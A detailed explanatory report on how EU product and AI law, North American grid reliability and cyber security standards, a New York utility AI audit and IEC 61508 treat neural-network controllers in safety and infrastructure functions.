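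The camera company may need a notified body under either reading. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and their manufacturers may do their own assessment only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. It would be hard to show that existing standards do this for a neural network. The dispute matters more to a robot maker that builds the same frozen network into its own robot, because ordinary industrial robots are on neither list. On the narrow reading, the robot maker could assess the network without a notified body. A cautious company would still use one, since it might otherwise have to withdraw its robots if the authorities took the broad reading.

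### The AI Act and public infrastructure

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. In the proposed law, these included safety components used to manage road traffic or to supply water, gas, heating and electricity, as Sovrano and Masetti (2022) noted in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*. The final law keeps that class and adds critical digital infrastructure. The provider of such a system must, among other things, manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. A utility that develops a system for its own use is also a provider.

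Sovrano and Masetti expected European standards to open the way for AI in critical infrastructure by the end of 2024. Instead, the standards were late, and lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The main dates for learned controllers are now:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including the duty to use notified bodies |
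| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk systems in infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk systems in regulated products; deadline for matching rules on machinery |

Notified bodies have almost no role in assessing infrastructure AI. Among the stand-alone uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body, so the provider of a safety system for a city's water supply assesses its own work. A camera that protects one worker from a robot arm may therefore get more outside scrutiny than a system that protects the water of thousands of households.

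The 2026 amendment also changed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The pump network's purpose is to save electricity, so its classification depends on whether its failure would be dangerous. If an alarm and two hours of stored water give operators time to take over, the network's owner can argue that its failure endangers nobody. Without those protections, a wrong command could leave a hospital without water, and the network would probably be high-risk.

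In this respect, the AI Act is broader than the Machinery Regulation, whose notified-body duty depends on whether the network performs a safety function. It also gives owners a legal reason, in addition to the engineering one, to put independent limits around a learned controller.

If a provider lawfully puts the first unit of a model into service before the high-risk rules start in December 2027, it can keep supplying identical units without meeting those rules. A significant design change ends this exemption, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A utility therefore has an incentive to install a controller before the rules start and then leave its design unchanged. It is uncertain whether retraining counts as a significant design change, and a provider would be unwise to assume that it does not.

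The amendment took machinery out of the main high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Parliament had wanted to do this for all the product laws concerned, but the final text did it only for machinery. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, the robot maker has to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements on machine learning, but not the AI Act's more detailed ones on matters such as training data.

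### Liability for software and updates

A CE mark does not protect a manufacturer from claims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless, as a negligence claim would require.

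Under the directive, people can claim compensation for injury and for some damage to property and data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive does not cover purely financial losses. If the safety camera fails and the robot breaks a worker's arm, the worker can claim against the camera company. But if the camera stops the robot for no reason and the factory loses a day's production, the factory has to rely on its contract.

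Proving a defect in a neural network could be very difficult, so the directive lets courts order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect once the claimant shows that one is likely. It must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A weak conformity assessment can therefore count against the manufacturer with the safety authorities and later in court.

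In most member states, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Companies whose networks fail in surprising ways may be tempted to use this defence, but they would struggle to do so if they had not tested for conditions missing from the training data, because engineers know well that networks can fail in such conditions.

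Liability continues after the sale for as long as the manufacturer controls the software. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that both a faulty update and a missing security update can make the manufacturer liable. If the camera company sends out a new network in 2028 that works better in fog but overlooks people in orange jackets, it is liable for the resulting injuries, even though the camera was safe when sold. The court must also consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product's safety. If the factory substantially modifies the camera by retraining it without the company's involvement, the factory takes on the manufacturer's liability for the modified product.

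Member states must write these rules into national law, and some are late. Januschewsky reports that on 4 December 2026, five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

The directive also does little about companies that only operate a learned controller. A utility that buys one and runs it badly is liable mainly under national law, which usually requires the victim to prove fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies that develop, supply and use an AI system. Lawmakers were still split in October 2026 over whether to revive liability rules for AI, according to *Von der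 Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

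## What do North American grid rules let a learned system do?

A utility in the United States can often train a controller without a licensed engineer, but mandatory reliability standards limit how it may use that controller on the high-voltage grid. A certified person must staff each control desk, and another organisation must approve certain automatic schemes before they go into service. The operating standards discussed here do not mention machine learning. They allow a learned system to advise operators, but whether it may act by itself depends on what it controls and whether it keeps changing.

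### How the standards became mandatory

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario, leaving about 50 million people without electricity. Several transmission lines had sagged into trees, and the local utility's alarm software had failed without its operators noticing. Compliance with reliability rules was then largely voluntary in the United States. A joint US–Canadian investigation recommended making the rules mandatory and penalising violations, and Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

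The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC in 2006 to write and enforce the standards, and the first mandatory ones took effect in 2007. FERC must still approve new standards. *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP–003–11* (2026), for example, approved new rules on managing cyber security. NERC shares monitoring and enforcement with six Regional Entities, such as Texas RE. Canadian provinces arrange their own enforcement of the standards.

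NERC's standards cover the bulk grid, meaning the high-voltage network and the larger power stations. Local distribution is mainly a matter for the states. The standards would therefore usually not apply to a learned controller that adjusts the voltage on one neighbourhood's power line, but they would apply to one that does the same job at a major substation.

### Why software cannot fill the operator's post

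The operator credentials standard applies to three kinds of organisation. A Reliability Coordinator oversees a wide area and can direct the other two to act. A Transmission Operator runs the high-voltage network in its own area, and a Balancing Authority keeps generation matched to demand. Operators at all three must have shown competence in subjects that NERC lists. Reliability Coordinator operators have eight subjects, including emergency operations, voltage control and protection systems.

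NERC's glossary defines a System Operator as an individual at the control centre of a balancing authority, transmission operator or reliability coordinator who operates the bulk grid, or directs its operation, in real time. Software is not an individual, so it cannot fill the post however capable it is. A language model could probably pass the multiple-choice certification exam, but the company would still need a person on shift.

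The exception for supervised staff without a certificate doesn't cover learned systems either, because it applies to "personnel", which plainly means people. Even if a regulator read the word to include software, the operator would have to follow the software's actions closely enough to supervise it. That is possible for a system that makes a few recommendations an hour, but not for one that issues commands faster than anyone can read them.

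The glossary also defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of part of the bulk grid. Discussing options does not count. If a learned system detects that a transmission line is close to its limit and advises the operator to reduce a power station's output by 100 MW, that is only a recommendation. It becomes an Operating Instruction when the operator phones the station and gives the order. The person who answers must repeat the order back, and the station must carry it out unless doing so is impossible, unsafe or illegal.

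If the learned system sent the order straight to the power station, no operating personnel would have given a command, so the station would have no clear duty under the reliability standards to obey. A contract or market rule could create that duty, as happens with the automatic signals that many power stations already follow.

An advisory system can also create training duties. NERC's training standard, PER-005-2, requires companies to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability, train their operators in them, and verify that each operator can perform the tasks assigned. If a task changes, the company has six months to verify that its operators can perform the new version. An operator who used to compare a dozen line flows might now have to judge whether a recommendation makes sense, which is arguably a different task. The company would also be wise to keep training operators to work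 without the software, in case it fails. The standard covers only people, so it does not require anyone to test the learned system.

### What already runs without approval

Some grid controls act without an operator approving each action. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line within about a tenth of a second. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to keep supply and demand in balance. At four-second intervals, it sends new targets 21,600 times a day. The operator watches the results and can take over.

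Automatic generation control works from a number called the area control error. Leaving out small corrections, the formula is:

area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number that reflects how strongly the area should respond when the grid's frequency drifts. Suppose an area is scheduled to export 500 MW but is exporting only 450 MW. Suppose also that the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60, and that B is −100 MW per tenth of a hertz. The first part of the formula gives −50 MW and the second subtracts another 20 MW. The area is therefore 70 MW short, and the software signals power stations to produce more.

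A learned controller could decide how to divide that 70 MW among the power stations. NERC's balancing standard limits how large the error may be and how long it may last, but does not prescribe how the software must correct it, so a Balancing Authority could install a learned version without asking NERC to approve the algorithm. The Balancing Authority would be accountable for the results, and would violate the standard if it stayed outside one of the limits for more than 30 consecutive minutes. The certified operator would still be responsible for the desk.

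This kind of rule suits slow, reversible adjustments. If the network divides the 70 MW badly, the operator sees the error on screen within seconds and usually has minutes to correct it. But checking results afterwards is a poor safeguard for a scheme that operates once every few years and cuts off thousands of customers when it does, and NERC regulates such schemes differently.

### AI in control rooms today

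In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC took the position that AI may support operators but the operator has the final input. The paper also analyses human factors, which affect whether operators would notice a bad recommendation. It is not a reliability standard, so ignoring it would not in itself put a company in violation.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a later presentation for Texas RE, similarly describes AI as a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators. It calls for human review of AI recommendations and advises companies to fit AI into the existing standards. Texas RE rates AI as a moderate risk because of data problems, algorithmic errors and data centres' heavy electricity use. NERC's own recent work has concentrated on data centres' electricity demand. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026)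 reports that NERC sent FERC a proposal on the subject in November 2026.

Operators can have the final say on what an advisory system recommends. A scheme that must act in a fraction of a second leaves no time for that, so people can decide only whether to install it and when to switch it on.

Most of the AI that utilities describe publicly is advisory or is used away from the control desk. Forecasting is the most established use. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, is working with Google on weather and demand forecasts. The utility's finance chief said that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can mean a difference of about 100 MW in demand, and that emergency power can cost up to $100,000 an hour (Utility Dive, 2026). Operators have always worked from forecasts, and they still make the decisions when a learned system produces the forecast.

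Other tools are closer to real-time decisions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine-learning systems that give operators recommendations at critical moments. EPRI (2026), an electricity research institute, presented an application that uses a language model to answer questions about grid alarms and operating data and explain the results. Such a tool could help during a major fault, when hundreds of alarms may arrive together, but it could also mislead operators if it left out an important alarm. In 2003, operators did not know that their alarms had stopped working.

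A teaching example from Dziho's presentation shows how an advisory system can miss problems without operators noticing. Dziho trained a model to predict which points on a small distribution network would have abnormal voltage. In a test on 45 points, it was right about 84% of the time, finding 16 of the 21 points at risk and raising two false alarms. The model was trained on a single snapshot of the network, so a commercial product should do better. But an operator's final input protects the grid only if the operator also checks the points the system did not flag, since anyone relying on this model's warnings alone would have missed five points at risk.

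Some utilities plan to let AI do more on its own. Santee Cooper intends to use AI agents to carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but would not tell reporters which ones. It said that people would remain accountable and manage the risks. Nothing in its announcement suggests that the agents will control the grid.

### Taking a learned load-shedding scheme through the rules

NERC's glossary defines a remedial action scheme (RAS) as one that detects "predetermined" conditions on the grid and automatically takes corrective action, such as disconnecting customers or power stations. The definition excludes automatic generation control and most ordinary protective relays.

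Suppose two transmission lines supply a valley, and each can carry 400 MW. On a hot afternoon the valley uses 560 MW, so each line carries 280 MW. If lightning knocks out one line, the other has to carry all 560 MW, which is 140% of its limit. The existing scheme detects the outage and disconnects a fixed 200 MW of customer load.

The utility wants to replace the scheme's logic with a frozen neural network trained on simulated faults. The network can disconnect any combination of 14 blocks of customers, each using 20 MW. Disconnecting eight blocks, or 160 MW, would remove the overload, and a written rule could also calculate that number. The network's advantage would be in choosing which eight. After a fault, air-conditioner motors can stall and drag down the voltage, so it helps to disconnect the areas where this is happening.

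The neural network probably still counts as a remedial action scheme (RAS), even though training set its triggers and nobody predetermined them. The utility has decided in advance that the scheme should respond to the loss of a line, and the network's parameters are fixed before it goes into service. Excluding schemes because their triggers were learned would also have the strange result of exempting the least predictable ones from review.

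NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes*, the standard also known as PRC-012-2, sets out nine requirements:

| Requirement | Who acts | What they must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Owner | Send the Reliability Coordinator the design, settings and supporting studies | Before service |
| R2 | Reliability Coordinator | Review the scheme and reply in writing | Within four full calendar months, or as agreed |
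| R3 | Owner | Resolve every reliability issue and obtain approval | Before service |
| R4 | Planning Coordinator | Evaluate the scheme against the current grid | At least every five years |
| R5 | Owner | Analyse each operation, or failure to operate | Within 120 days, or as agreed |
| R6 | Owner | Submit a plan to correct any deficiency | Within six full calendar months |
| R7 | Owner | Carry out the plan | On the plan's timetable |
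| R8 | Owner | Test that the scheme works | At least every six years, or twelve for "limited impact" schemes |
| R9 | Reliability Coordinator | Update a database of schemes | At least every twelve months |

The Planning Coordinator is the organisation that studies how the grid in its area will need to develop.

The owner must describe the conditions the scheme responds to, the actions it takes, and the logic and parameters that control it. If a neural network controls the scheme, the owner could technically meet the last requirement by submitting a file of all the network's parameters, but reviewers would learn almost nothing from it. Reviewers must also verify that the scheme's logic "appropriately correlates desired actions (outputs) with events and conditions (inputs)". For a neural network, they would have to simulate a wide range of faults and check how it responds.

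The standard does not expressly require the owner to explain why the network disconnects one block of customers instead of another. In this respect it is easier to satisfy than an engineer's duty of responsible charge. But the Reliability Coordinator can ask for more information on any aspect of the scheme and makes the final decision, so it could refuse approval if it considered the network too opaque.

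NERC chose the Reliability Coordinator as reviewer because it has the widest view of the grid and is less likely to have a stake in the scheme. The standard's supporting material recommends a review panel with expertise in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment, but does not list machine learning. The coordinator can invite outside specialists, but they have no vote.

**Unwanted operation.** If one component malfunctions and sets off the scheme by mistake, the grid must stay stable, its equipment must stay within its ratings, and the outage must not spread. According to the supporting material, the worst case is often the scheme taking every action available to it. In the valley, that would disconnect all 14 blocks, or 280 MW, when nothing is wrong.

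The utility can go further and test every combination. With 14 blocks there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations. If each simulation takes ten seconds, one computer can test them all in about 46 hours for a given state of the grid. This is possible only because the network has a limited number of actions. The utility would repeat the tests for other states, such as a mild night or a day when a nearby power station is out of service. If the grid survives every combination, it survives any choice the network could make in those states. Like the worst-case calculations for the pumping station, this result holds for any set of parameters, provided that separate hardware lets the scheme act only once per event.

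It is harder to show that the scheme will act when it should. If a single component fails when the scheme needs to operate, the grid must still meet its performance requirements. Owners often meet this rule by installing two of everything. Two copies of the same network protect the valley if one computer breaks down, but the second copy would repeat any wrong decision not to act. Voting among several identical copies, which is a common way to prevent unwanted operation, has the same weakness.

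The standard may not require the owner to consider this kind of mistake. Its tests concern component malfunctions, but a network that gives a wrong answer on healthy hardware is still computing what its parameters specify. Such a mistake is a systematic failure, which comes from the design rather than from worn-out equipment. However, the Reliability Coordinator decides what counts as a component, so it could treat the network as one and require the grid to withstand its wrong answers.

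A careful coordinator should do so. The utility could then add a simple backup that disconnects a fixed 200 MW if the remaining line is still overloaded after a few seconds. The supporting material accepts automatic backups as a way to make a scheme dependable. With this backup, the network's mistakes would leave the line overloaded for a few seconds, which it can normally tolerate. The backup might act too late to prevent a rapid voltage collapse, so the utility would have to study that case separately.

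The standard exempts "limited impact" schemes from the tests on component malfunction and failure. To qualify, a scheme must not be able to cause or contribute to cascading outages, instability or voltage collapse on the bulk grid, whether it operates by mistake or fails to operate. The Reliability Coordinator decides whether a new scheme qualifies. NERC's examples include schemes that disconnect customers to relieve an overloaded line and schemes that protect a contained area from voltage collapse.

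The valley scheme might therefore qualify if studies showed that even a complete blackout would stay within the valley, though the valley's size could count against it. Before the standard took effect, the western region had its own category for minor schemes, which NERC accepted as a starting point. That category excluded any scheme whose failure could cut off 300 MW or more of customer demand. The valley uses 560 MW, so a scheme for a smaller town would have a better chance.

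A limited-impact scheme is probably the easiest place to introduce a learned RAS. It still needs approval, but the consequences of a mistake are small by definition. The drawback is that the owner need not test the scheme against component failures and must test it in operation only half as often. A cautious coordinator might still ask for those tests when the technology is new.

**Periodic evaluation.** The Planning Coordinator must check at least every five years that the scheme still works and does not interfere with other schemes. The grid changes between evaluations, and NERC gives the example of a scheme that disconnects too many customers because demand has grown since it was designed. With a written rule, an engineer can usually tell which changes matter. A learned scheme may also depend on patterns that nobody identified, such as the usual relationship between voltage and time of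 day, and a new solar farm or data centre could alter these within months. The standard allows earlier evaluations, and the owner of a learned scheme should probably ask for one after any large change nearby.

**Analysis after each operation.** Whenever the scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner must determine whether it "responded as designed". For a network, this test only makes sense if the owner has written a specification separate from the network's parameters. If the parameters were the design, the network would always respond as designed, even if it blacked out the valley unnecessarily. For the valley, the specification could require the scheme to bring the remaining line below 400 MW within one second of a fault, and to disconnect no more than 40 MW beyond what is necessary. Applying this specification would not require anyone to explain the network's choices.

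The owner must also check whether the right conditions triggered the scheme, whether it solved the problem and whether it had harmful side effects. These checks concern the grid's behaviour, so they work equally well for learned and written logic.

**Functional tests.** Regular tests verify that the scheme detects the state of the grid correctly and takes the right action in time. The owner may test it in segments and can count real operations as tests. For a written rule with four branches, a few test cases can cover every branch. For a learned system, the same cases would show that its sensors, communications and switches work, but would reveal little about how it responds to other faults. The six- and twelve-year test intervals reflect the risk of hidden equipment faults, and are too long for a learned system that could become outdated much sooner.

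### What happens when the owner retrains the network

An owner must repeat review and approval before putting a "functionally modified" scheme into service. Functional modifications include changes to the conditions the scheme monitors, changes to the actions it takes, and changes to its logic "beyond correcting existing errors". Retraining changes how the network turns measurements into actions, so it would normally count as a change of logic.

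An owner might try to use two exceptions in the standard. One applies to the level at which a scheme switches on. If that level is a flow of 500 MW on two lines, the owner can lower it to 450 MW without a new review, as long as nothing else in the scheme has to change. Lowering the level has one predictable effect, while retraining can change every response, as at the pumping station. This difference weakens any argument that the exception should cover retraining because it also changes only numbers.

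An owner who retrains the network could not honestly claim the exception for correcting errors, though this exception is more tempting. Suppose the network once disconnected too few customers, and the owner retrains it to fix this. Retraining to correct one response can alter others. When a programmer corrects a typing error in a written rule, reviewers can see that the rest of the rule is unchanged. A Reliability Coordinator would therefore have good reason to insist on a full review of the retrained network.

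These rules effectively prevent a remedial action scheme (RAS) from learning in service. If a network adjusted its parameters every night, each adjustment would create a modified scheme that needed approval in advance. The coordinator could not avoid this by approving the learning method, because the duty applies to each modified scheme. A network with fixed parameters is compatible with the standard. If each review took the full four months, the owner could update the network at most three times a year, although the owner and coordinator can agree on a faster schedule.

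Corrections can be slow too. Suppose the network disconnects too many customers on 1 July 2027. The owner has until 29 October to analyse the event and until the end of April 2028 to submit a correction plan. If the owner submits a retrained network with the plan, the coordinator has until the end of August to review it. The fix could take 14 months without anyone missing a deadline. Meanwhile, grid operators may restrict how much power flows into the valley, which gives the owner a reason to move faster.

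An owner who wants frequent updates could keep the network outside the scheme. For example, the network could recommend a new arming level each season, and an engineer could check it and enter it into a conventional scheme. The exception for arming levels appears to permit this without a new review. If the network changed the level by itself throughout the day, it would in effect be part of the scheme's logic, and the owner would probably need approval.

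A mathematical proof might make these reviews easier if it can cover a large enough network. Grid operators outside North America have also worked with learned controllers under different rules.

### Do the cyber security standards address AI?

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards protect the grid's control systems from attack. FERC describes them as results-based, which means they specify no particular technology. The blogger Tom Alrich writes in *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* (Energy Central, February 2026) that the standards neither permit nor prohibit AI, because NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI became important.

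Alrich argues that an AI agent should never control the bulk grid. He says nobody can fully audit a large language model or permanently fix its faults, and the grid needs complete certainty that a controller will not, for example, cut off a line in response to a nonexistent emergency. But conventional equipment doesn't offer that certainty either. The RAS standard assumes that schemes will sometimes operate by mistake and requires the grid to survive when they do. Alrich's argument is stronger against a language model with access to many controls than against a small network that can only choose among 14 blocks of customers.

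Alrich sees no CIP problem if a language model only advises an authorised person. The CIP standards apply to systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, and in Alrich's view a model that only gives advice cannot do that. This is probably too simple, because control rooms already protect the software that displays the state of the grid, which also only informs people. If operators came to depend on a learned system during emergencies, a false recommendation could harm the grid well within 15 minutes, and an auditor might reasonably decide that the CIP standards apply.

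A learned controller that operates major equipment on the bulk grid would normally be subject to these rules. The utility would have to control who can access it, install security patches and keep records of changes. But Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a supplier can update a model and change how a tool behaves without altering the baseline, the utility's official record of the system's configuration. The utility's change process may then miss the update. Retraining a model used in a RAS would still require a new review, but an advisory tool that runs on a supplier's computers may have no such second check. A utility could close much of this gap by requiring the supplier to keep the model frozen and give notice before replacing it.

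NERC has treated AI mainly as a possible target for attackers. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), a review of the CIP standards, includes a scenario in which an attacker tampers with the data used to train an autonomous voltage system. The system then repeatedly adjusts several transformers up and down, which destabilises the grid and cuts off customers. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a presentation by a NERC manager, lists 21 risks from an industry survey with 88 responses. Attacks on AI tools ranked 18th, and supply-chain attacks ranked first.

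The roadmap's recommendations cover matters such as stronger login checks, encrypted communications and cloud services, and none is specific to AI. They would make tampering harder, but would not stop a neural network from failing because its training data left out an unusual storm. The CIP standards deal with security, and NERC has no equivalent standard on whether a learned model is good enough for its job.

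The rules on cloud computing may limit AI more than any rule about AI itself. Many advanced models run on their suppliers' computers, but the CIP standards developed around equipment that utilities control. NERC has given high priority to a project on cloud services, and Buchanan reports that the project team was meeting in person every month in mid-2026. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100-series" of standards, which would offer a more flexible alternative for cloud and third-party systems. If NERC adopts the series, utilities should find it easier to use large models near the control room, though they would still need a certified operator at the desk.

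Such changes can take years. In March 2026, FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* approved 11 revised CIP standards that accommodate virtual machines, which let one computer act as several. NERC began its project on the subject in 2016, when the technology was already common in ordinary data centres. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, acknowledged that the industry's operating environment is changing faster than the standards, according to the American Public Power Association.

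### New York's audit of utility AI

State regulators can examine systems that NERC's standards do not cover. In September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of the AI they use, along with their policies and procedures for it. The commission said the extent of that use was unclear. It was concerned about errors, bias, cyber attacks and "functional brittleness", which presumably means a system works well in familiar conditions but fails in others.

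The known uses of AI in New York are mostly advisory. Utilities use it to predict outages and electricity demand, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data and manage vegetation near its lines. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service and inspections, and to find equipment problems early. A learned controller on a local network could appear in the inventory even though no reliability standard required its owner to report it.

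The commission's definition of an AI system covers machines that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people, so it includes advisory systems and closed-loop control. Read literally, it might also include a conventional RAS with a written rule, which also makes decisions for an objective. California's failed bill on utility AI had a similar problem with reclosers and earthquake valves. A broad definition does less harm in New York because the order requires utilities to report their systems and does not ban any.

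The commission plans to compare the utilities' procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for managing AI. The inventory would be more useful if it also recorded which systems act without human approval, whether their models are frozen, and who approves new versions. Otherwise, a demand forecast and a network that can disconnect 280 MW of customers would look much the same on the list.

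## Does IEC 61508 forbid learned software in a safety function?

IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, does not forbid learned software in a safety function. The 2010 edition, still current in late 2026, marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above, but a developer can use it by justifying the choice to an independent assessor. The standard's ordinary software requirements are a bigger obstacle. NERC's rules for remedial action schemes mainly test what a scheme does to the grid, while IEC 61508 also covers how engineers develop the software, and its requirements assume that people wrote down what the software should do and how it should do it.

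### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases. Lundteigen (2026) groups them in *Functional Safety* into risk analysis, planning, design and installation, and operation. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2024) uses a pressure vessel as an example of such a system. Sensors measure the pressure, a safety controller applies an if–then rule, and a shutdown valve closes when the rule's condition is met.

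In the first phases, engineers work out what can go wrong and how often. Suppose the vessel normally holds gas at 10 bar and could burst above 16 bar, killing a worker nearby. The engineers estimate that the ordinary pressure controller will fail about once every five years and let the pressure climb. Under the standard, they cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years, unless they also build that controller as a safety system.

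The company then decides how much risk it will accept, say one burst in 100,000 years. A mechanical relief valve that works 99 times out of 100 would reduce bursts from one in 5 years to one in 500 years. The shutdown function has to supply the remaining factor of 200, so it may fail at most once in every 200 emergencies. That is a probability of failure on demand of 0.005, which falls in the range for SIL 2:

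| | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probability of failure on demand applies to functions that a plant needs less than once a year on average, such as this one. The hourly rate applies to functions it needs more often or continuously. A rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, is one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years.

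The company can assign the SIL before it chooses the technology. Braband and Schäbe note in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that this analysis treats the controller as a black box, so a neural network doing the same job would need the same SIL. They expect an assistance system to need no SIL if a person can always override it, but this is too lenient for some advisory systems. Sovrano and Masetti point out that the standard can also cover decision-support tools whose errors affect safety. An operator with ten seconds to act may have no real chance to override a wrong recommendation.

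In the design phases, engineers choose hardware that is reliable enough. For a single device, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly:

probability = λ × T ÷ 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test, and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a hidden fault has, on average, existed for half the interval. If the company tests the vessel's shutdown function once a year (every 8,760 hours), the figures might be:

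| | Hidden dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0009 |
| Controller hardware | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 |
| Shutdown valve | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0035 |
| Total | | 0.0045 |

The total meets the target of 0.005. If the company tested only every two years, the total would double to about 0.009. That is still within the SIL 2 range, but the vessel would have less protection than it needs.

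An assessor independent of the designers must then judge whether the function meets its SIL, before anyone pressurises the vessel. After any later modification, the company must return to the earliest phase the change affects. Retraining a neural network would mean repeating at least the software phases and the assessment.

### Why software has no failure rate

The calculation for the vessel contains no figure for software. Valves stick and sensors drift at rates engineers can estimate from past failures, but software does not wear out. If a programmer types 41 bar instead of 14, the valve stays open in every emergency.

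Other faults appear only under rare conditions, such as when two sensors disagree during a restart. How often such a fault causes harm depends on how often those conditions occur, but anyone who knew the fault well enough to estimate this would fix it instead.

These are systematic failures, and IEC 61508 handles them differently from worn-out hardware. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the next edition's software part, their probability generally cannot be quantified. A company that has followed all of the standard's requirements may still claim that a function meets its target. Lundteigen explains that, besides setting a reliability target, the SIL therefore determines how much effort developers must put into specification, design methods, tools and checks, with stricter requirements at SIL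 3 than at SIL 1.

The committee based these requirements on industrial experience and judgement. That is a reasonable basis for conventional software, which engineers have used in safety systems for decades, but it gives much less support to the claim that the same steps would make a trained network equally safe.

Traceability is one of the main requirements. Suppose the vessel's specification requires the valve to close within two seconds when the pressure exceeds 14 bar. The designer assigns that requirement to a module that compares the pressure with a limit, the programmer writes a line containing the number 14, and a tester tries 13.9 and 14.1 bar. An assessor can then trace from the requirements to the code to find any requirement that nobody implemented, and from the code back to the requirements to find any code that no requirement calls for. If someone later changes 14 to 13, engineers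 can use the same links to find which tests to repeat.

Now suppose the company wants a neural network to close the valve, because the network can detect a runaway reaction from temperature and flow before the pressure reaches 14 bar. No line of the program contains the requirement. The developer can only link every requirement to the whole network, which does not help an assessor find a missing requirement or an unwanted behaviour.

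Engineers had similar doubts about programmable controllers in the 1980s. According to Lundteigen, many of them trusted hardwired relays because relays were easier to understand and verify. They worried that software could hide faults for years, that changes could introduce new ones, and that nobody had agreed on how to develop safety-critical software. The industry responded by developing methods, and the IEC first published IEC 61508 in 1998. Learned software could gain acceptance the same way, but developers of neural networks cannot simply adopt the methods that made programmable controllers acceptable, because those methods depend on people specifying the behaviour in detail.

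### What "not recommended" requires

The software part of IEC 61508 has tables that rate development techniques at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or having no recommendation either way. In the software architecture table, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" has no recommendation at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4. Dynamic reconfiguration, in the next row, is also "not recommended" from SIL 2 up, which is a further problem for a model that keeps learning in service.

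Under the 2010 edition, a developer who uses a "not recommended" technique or leaves out a "highly recommended" one should explain the reasons during safety planning, refer to the software properties listed in the standard's Annex C, and agree the reasons with the assessor. A "not recommended" mark is therefore a strong presumption against a technique, not a ban.

Sovrano and Masetti list the properties that the standard treats AI as endangering:

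- correctness with respect to the software safety requirements
- freedom from design faults
- simplicity and understandability
- predictable behaviour
- a design that people can verify and test

For the vessel, the developer could reasonably argue that a frozen network is predictable, since the same readings always produce the same output. Simulated emergencies would provide some evidence of correctness. Understandability would be much harder to show. The developer would also have to explain why the vessel needs a network at all, and if closing the valve at 14 bar always prevents a burst, the assessor has a good reason to refuse the network.

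The main practical obstacle is getting the assessor's agreement. An assessor who approves an unusual technique shares some of the blame if it fails, and cannot cite an established method to justify the decision. Sovrano and Masetti write that the standard "practically" forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. This overstates what the text says, but it may fairly describe how cautious companies and assessors respond to it.

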